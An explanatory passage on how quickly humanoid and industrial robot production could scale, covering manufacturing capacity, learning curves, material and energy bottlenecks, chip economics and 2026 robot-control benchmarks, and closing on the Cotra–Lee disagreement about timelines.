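To show that industry could make robots in huge numbers, Shulman compares robot production with car production. Carmakers produce more than 60 million cars a year and earn over $2 trillion, while makers of industrial robots produce hundreds of thousands of machines and earn tens of billions. A year's output of cars weighs as much as about a billion human-sized robots, assuming 1.5 tonnes per car and roughly 90 kilograms per robot. Switching car factories to robots would resemble American factories' switch from civilian to military goods in the Second World War. Shulman thinks the combined output of robots could overtake that of human arms and legs in less than a year.

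Weight is a poor guide to both cost and factory space, however. $2 trillion spread over a billion robots is only $2,000 each, but some of the better industrial robots cost $50,000. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, while car factories make about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car factory would give about 54 million robots a year. Robot makers are new to mass production and will probably learn to use space better, but making a billion a year would require 18 times the output per square foot or many more factories.

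Car factories also don't make all the parts a humanoid needs. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that convert a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world currently makes enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. They think strong demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

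They consider a scenario in which robots become capable of most manual work at the end of 2027. Builders in China could complete new factories in six to nine months. In most Western countries, a new factory would take two years or more, but converting a car plant would take six to ten months. They think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030, up from about 16,000 in 2025. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

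Todd is far more optimistic and thinks robot production could reach a billion a year within five years. Starting from 10,000, that means tenfold growth every year. The fastest growth in the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected was 4.65-fold a year, for American synthetic rubber. One reader guessed in the comments on *How quickly could robots scale up?* that superintelligent AI could reach a billion within about a year. Todd replied that profit margins of 90% to 99% would be a huge incentive, but conceded that wartime incentives and coordination were probably stronger.

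Denain and Rivière assume that human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their forecast describes the years before robots build other robots in large numbers. Ten million new robots a year, each doing the work of six labourers, would add the equivalent of 60 million workers annually, less than 2% of the world's workforce. If production then doubled every year, annual production would pass a billion robots in 2037.

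### How learning curves speed up the loop

Manufacturing costs tend to fall by a similar percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. This is called a learning curve. Solar panel costs fall by about 20% per doubling, and Todd cites estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the solar figure to robots. They calculate that reaching a billion robots a year would take about 16.6 doublings, which would cut the cost of a robot by 97.5%, from $100,000 to about $2,500. That is close to the $2,000 per robot that the car industry's revenue would cover, but robots would get this cheap only at the end of the expansion. The result also depends heavily on how much the cost falls with each doubling. At 5%, a robot would still cost about $43,000.

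Forethought uses learning curves to estimate how the loop would accelerate. If robots and other machines become half as expensive to make, the same effort produces twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Across the whole economy, halving costs has taken about three doublings of production, and Davidson and Hadshar think one to five is likely for robots. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in robots, or ten doublings, would take.

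| Doublings needed to halve costs | If the first doubling takes 1 year | If the first doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 8.7 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |

These times hold only if factories, power lines and machine tools get cheaper as quickly as robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the slowest-improving kind of equipment could hold back the rest.

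They think doubling times could fall to days or weeks in the long run, because fruit flies, which have brains and can manipulate objects, can double their numbers in days. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Shulman, Wiblin objected to such comparisons because larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman agreed but attributed much of the pattern to the effort of finding food and, in humans, to years of learning. Robots would not need those years, because a trained mind can be copied into each new one immediately, but a machine economy would still have to make thousands of different parts that fruit flies don't need.

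### Which steps robots would have to take over

For the loop to run without people, robots would have to do all the work of making more robots, from mining and refining materials to making parts and control chips and assembling them. They would also have to build factories and power plants and repair everything that broke.

Lee doubts that robots will manage all this soon. In Asterisk he describes a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He also points to awkward jobs scattered around the world. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there for the last 1%. Some knowledge also exists only in people's heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks it might take decades to restart the factories.

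Cotra replies that AI companies would have a strong incentive to train AI on such knowledge, and that more general AI could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to sustain and expand itself without people. Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

Their dispute concerns AI that needs no people, but chips could keep their value even if AI still needed people for a small share of physical work. Suppose people must do 1% of physical work, robots do the rest, and neither can replace the other. If everyone available for physical work concentrated on that 1%, output could rise a hundredfold before a shortage of human labour limited it again. If people had to do 10%, output could rise tenfold. Lee thinks a civilisation run by AI might need millions, tens of millions or even hundreds of millions of people. Each of these is a small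 fraction of the world workforce of about 3.5 billion.

Lee's views on timing are a stronger reason to doubt that chip buying would continue. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Additional chips could stop being worth buying well before then.

Energy production would have to grow as well. Shulman says the best solar panels already return the energy used to make them in under a year, or about eight months in very sunny places. As with robots, doubling would take longer than this if production expanded quickly, because building new panel factories would also use energy. He expects better technology to outweigh this and cut the doubling time for energy to about a month, which is much shorter than today's figures support.

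Copper could become scarce if solar power grew enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with current solar technology would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the estimated 6.6 billion in known and undiscovered deposits. Those deposits would allow roughly a 30-fold increase if all their copper went to solar power. Ordinary rock contains far more copper, but extracting it would require better technology.

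Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. This history is good evidence about how much material industry can eventually obtain, but weaker evidence about how quickly, since past economies had decades to adapt and a robot economy might need several times as much copper within a few years.

Governments could slow the loop by refusing permits. Rich countries already restrict construction of homes, factories and power plants, and Shulman accepts that regulation has made nuclear power uncompetitive in most places. But he expects the rewards from robots to be far greater than those from nuclear power. If the United States held back, a country such as the United Arab Emirates could allow construction and perhaps raise its income a hundredfold, and rivals would fear falling behind militarily.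 MacAskill and Moorhouse also think one permissive country could soon have most of the world's industry. That country would still need ore, parts and chip-making machines from elsewhere, so a few restrictive suppliers could delay its growth.

### What the loop would do for chips

Once buying had reached the stopping point, the number of chips worth owning would double every 21 years with ordinary growth in capital. If robots and factories doubled every two years, the number of chips worth owning could too. If physical capacity doubled every year, as fast as chips in the worked example, the ratio between them would stay constant and a chip's value would not fall.

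Running the robots would also require AI chips. If the AI for one robot cost $10 an hour and a chip rented for $2 an hour, each working robot would use five chips. Todd expects this cost to become negligible within about six years, because AI software gets roughly three times as efficient each year. Most lasting demand for chips would therefore come from planning and designing what the robots build.

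Robots could also make chips cheaper. Shulman suggests that once chip technology stopped improving, factories could make the same design for many years in much larger numbers, which might cut the cost of buying a chip tenfold. This would not make electricity cheaper, so if electricity starts at 10% of a chip's total cost, that total falls by about 80%, from $2 an hour to 38 cents. At σ = 0.5, the stopping point then rises from 10.2 to about 24 times the initial cognitive work, before any growth in physical capacity. Robots could also make electricity cheaper by building solar panels and power stations.

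Chips might initially become more expensive during a rapid expansion. In 2022 the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover the full value of that plant and equipment in one year, it would need to charge about 2.4 times as much. Shulman thinks buyers could afford this, because a $30,000 chip that does $100 of work an hour pays for itself in 300 hours, or in about a month at 2.4 times the price. But once the value of that work had fallen to $2 an hour, a chip bought at the original price would take 15,000 hours to pay for itself, or 1.7 years of continuous work, excluding the cost of electricity. An expansion of chip factories would therefore be much easier to finance if robots arrived before chips had lost most of their value.

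## Robot tests and deployments: whether brains or bodies hold robots back

How long a stall would last depends on what robots lack. If they mainly lack intelligence, plentiful AI could supply it, and physical labor would soon become plentiful too. If they lack strong hands, touch sensors, durable motors, training data or factories, the shortage of physical labor could last for years.

If steering a machine is cognitive work, as Binder argues, then having people operate a robot by remote control can show whether its brain or its body is holding it back. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot this way within hours, according to a reader's comment under Inference Magazine's article. The robot's body is good enough for any job a person can do by steering it, and only the brain is missing. For jobs that nobody can do this way, the robot needs a better body first.

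Robot makers run this trial constantly, because they often teach a robot by having a person steer it through a task hundreds of times. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes 15 challenges set by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, using robots with simple grippers and no force sensors. If people had already steered the grippers through those tasks, the bodies were adequate and the robots succeeded because their software improved.

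Factories already make thousands of humanoids, and in Asterisk, Cotra also suspects that poor brains, more than poor bodies, keep them from being very useful. Lee thinks the bodies fall short as well. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

### Better software on the same machines

Results from late 2026 support Cotra's view. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control software by its odds of outscoring π0, a model from 2024, on the same test. The leader's odds doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. However, the faster trend covers less than three months and is mostly due to two releases, Anthropic's Claude Fable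 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The robotics company XDOF compared two OpenAI models on real two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the test consists of 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

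Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model got five practice runs and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

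A simulation cannot show whether a real motor would overheat or a real finger would slip. Simulated cloth and friction are approximate, so the real task could be harder or easier. XDOF's T-shirt result suggests the laundry failures come at least partly from a lack of skill, because real robots with the right software can handle some cloth.

Language models are slower and more expensive at controlling robots than these success rates suggest. Playground finds that the best language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo-RC, another test. Including failed attempts, each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in AI charges. One attempt therefore takes about three minutes and costs $11.50, or $230 an hour, more than ten times the pay of an American manual labourer. If the cost of AI for a given level of performance kept falling thirteenfold a year, as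 Epoch AI has measured, in about a year controlling the robot would cost no more than paying the labourer.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds before each movement and was far too large to run on board a robot. When it steered a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot lasted only five seconds, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). A common remedy is to have a large model plan the work and a smaller, faster one control the movements.

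### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind uses that arrangement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces the company's latest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a trial on production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of a bin of loose parts and placed them in the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

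Google DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran. If the 96% success rate applies to each bracket, a robot picking one a minute for 20 hours would make 48 mistakes a day. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) estimates from interviews that established warehouse robots exceed 99% and may reach 99.9%. At 99.9%, the robot would make about one mistake a day. The trial also did not show whether the robot could handle other parts, keep working for months, or do the job more cheaply than a person or a simpler machine.

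Google DeepMind's laboratory tests of the model were broader, covering more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists several of the largest gains.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
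| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

Such gains would be hard to explain if robots' hands were the main limit on these tasks. But a company chooses tasks that its robots have some chance of doing, so the list provides little evidence about work that today's robot hands can't do.

### The obstacles one by one

Inference Magazine argues that robotics "isn't just an intelligence problem" and names specific things robots lack. Results from 2026 have weakened some of these objections much more than others.

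Robots have no equivalent of the internet to supply training data. Google once had a room full of robot arms practising around the clock, and later closed it. A single task has turned out to need only a modest amount of data. Physical Intelligence reported using less than nine hours of recordings for most of Holson's challenges. It is harder to get a robot to work with a different sock on a different table. Holson estimates that each step towards such flexibility takes about ten times as much data. Three steps would turn nine hours into 9,000, or about four and a half years of work for one person. A large company could easily pay for that for one task, but perhaps not for thousands.

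General-purpose models may avoid much of this expense. GPT-6 Astra could control a robot arm without special training for it, although Playground believes that AI companies have trained their newest models specifically for robots. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain considered transferring skills to new objects and places the main bottleneck, and advised readers not to assume that a robot can do this unless a test shows it. The results in new rooms in Artificial Analysis' test are some evidence of transfer, but only in simulation and after practice on the same task.

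**Simulation.** Inference Magazine accepted that robots could practise simple tasks in simulated worlds but doubted that this would teach fine movements. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general-purpose models, can now build a simulated copy of a real scene from camera images and generate thousands of practice runs in it. Google DeepMind combined these runs with recordings of real demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the new dexterity came from simulation. But AI is clearly helping to produce robot training data.

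**Strength.** An average man can lift more than 40 kg off the ground with both hands. NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg, and the Shadow hand, an advanced five-fingered model, only 4 kg. The 2026 trials hardly tested strength, because brackets, pastries and T-shirts are light. Machines without humanlike hands can already be strong enough. For example, Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Strength is mainly an obstacle for jobs that need both power and delicate fingers, such as much of plumbing.

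Holson thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots instead use a wrist camera that shows how the rubber fingers and the object deform, so sight can replace much more touch than he or Inference Magazine expected. Sight works less well when parts have to fit closely. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. People usually start a screw thread by feel. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time.

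Better control may still solve some of these cases. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. But those robots work on a known product in a factory. As of February, no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case, where the plug is often hidden from the camera.

**Motors and gears.** Electric motors are weak for their size and work badly when very small, which makes robot fingers hard to build. They also usually need gearboxes. The British research agency ARIA is funding possible replacements, including artificial muscles that contract under an electric current and magnets that do the work of gears. None of the tests described here used such parts. Existing motors are evidently good enough for a growing number of tasks, but the tests do not show how much of what a human hand can do is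 possible with them.

**Physical trials take time.** AI can suggest a new material for a robot's skin, but testing whether it survives a month of hard use takes a month. Engineers could test many designs at once and use simulation to discard the worst. AI also speeds up the work surrounding the trials. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 completed tasks with a robot dog about 20 times faster than the quickest human team had less than a year earlier, though it still struggled to move a ball precisely.

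Lee adds endurance to this list. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. The published tests contain very little about endurance. In one of the longest continuous demonstrations that Rivière and Denain describe, a humanoid sorted parcels for an hour with 95% accuracy at about a quarter of human speed.

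However, robots may not need to match the human body. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines around them, for example with bigger knobs. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks fragile and heavy items from storage, works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't handle. Redesigning workplaces is largely cognitive work, so abundant AI could partly make up for poor hands. Redesign would help most in factories and warehouses, and least in old houses and on building sites.

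### How many bodies there are

Even a perfect robot brain would have few bodies to control at first. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Barnett's figures suggest that two-thirds of workers in the United States do on-site work. If the same share holds for the world's 3.5 billion workers, the 2025 output equals one humanoid for roughly every 146,000 on-site workers.

Other robots are far more common. Factories buy hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, or a few million a decade. Most follow fixed routines, and better software could make some more flexible almost immediately. Amazon alone has deployed more than a million robotic units, most with limited autonomy. But a welding arm bolted to the floor cannot carry bricks, and a few million robots would be only about one for every thousand on-site workers.

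Robot prices vary widely. OpenAI's Thijs Simonian had GPT-6 Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with an arm that costs about $150. Kording and Marinescu put the average industrial robot at about $20,000. Rivière and Denain estimate that a Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000. They think households would buy large numbers of robots at around $20,000 if the machines could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability.

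The value of each robot also depends on its speed. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task. A robot working 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works 3.5 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so it would do the work of 0.35 to 1.2 people. Forethought assumes six in its calculation of doubling times. At today's speeds, 10 million new humanoids a year would replace 3.5 to 12 million workers instead of 60 million. Faster control software could close much of that gap without new factories.

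### What self-driving cars suggest about the delay

Self-driving cars show how long it can take for a working machine to become common. Waymo, Google's self-driving project, had cars on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. Lee recalls that Waymo's software was already handling 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which meant making a hundredth as many mistakes.

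Cotra thinks self-driving cars mainly lacked intelligence. If so, their history is a reason for caution on her side of the argument, because even a problem that only requires better intelligence can take people fifteen years to solve.

XDOF's results give a rough idea of the same delay for robots. Between the two Astra models, the failure rate fell from 80.4% to 58.8% in two months. If it kept falling at that pace, it would halve every four and a half months, reaching 1% after about two years and 0.1% after nearly three and a half. Waymo's experience suggests that the last failures would take longer to eliminate, since they come from rare situations. XDOF's tasks also cover only a small part of what workers do.

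Some differences should make robots quicker to deploy than self-driving cars. A dropped parcel does much less harm than a crash, and a factory can keep people away from the machine. Engineers also have far more capable AI now. Homes are harder settings for robots, partly because a humanoid that loses power falls over and could injure someone. Holson prefers a robot with arms on a wheeled base for that reason. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

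Waymo had a large advantage over robot makers, however, because carmakers already knew how to build reliable cars by the million. Even so, Lee expects Waymo to need years more to replace most taxis. He also cites Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour and seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from common, which Lee suspects is partly because profits are low. Low profits would be less of an obstacle in a stall, since useful robots would then be far more profitable.

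Cotra and Lee disagree less about the pace of manufacturing than their forecasts suggest. If production doubled every year from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and none wore out, the world would have 100 million by about 2037 and a billion by about 2040. That roughly matches Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to a fleet of that size. They disagree about whether today's humanoids mark the start of that growth. Cotra is inclined to think they do, while Lee would wait for a humanoid that has capable hands and does not have to go back to the factory every week.
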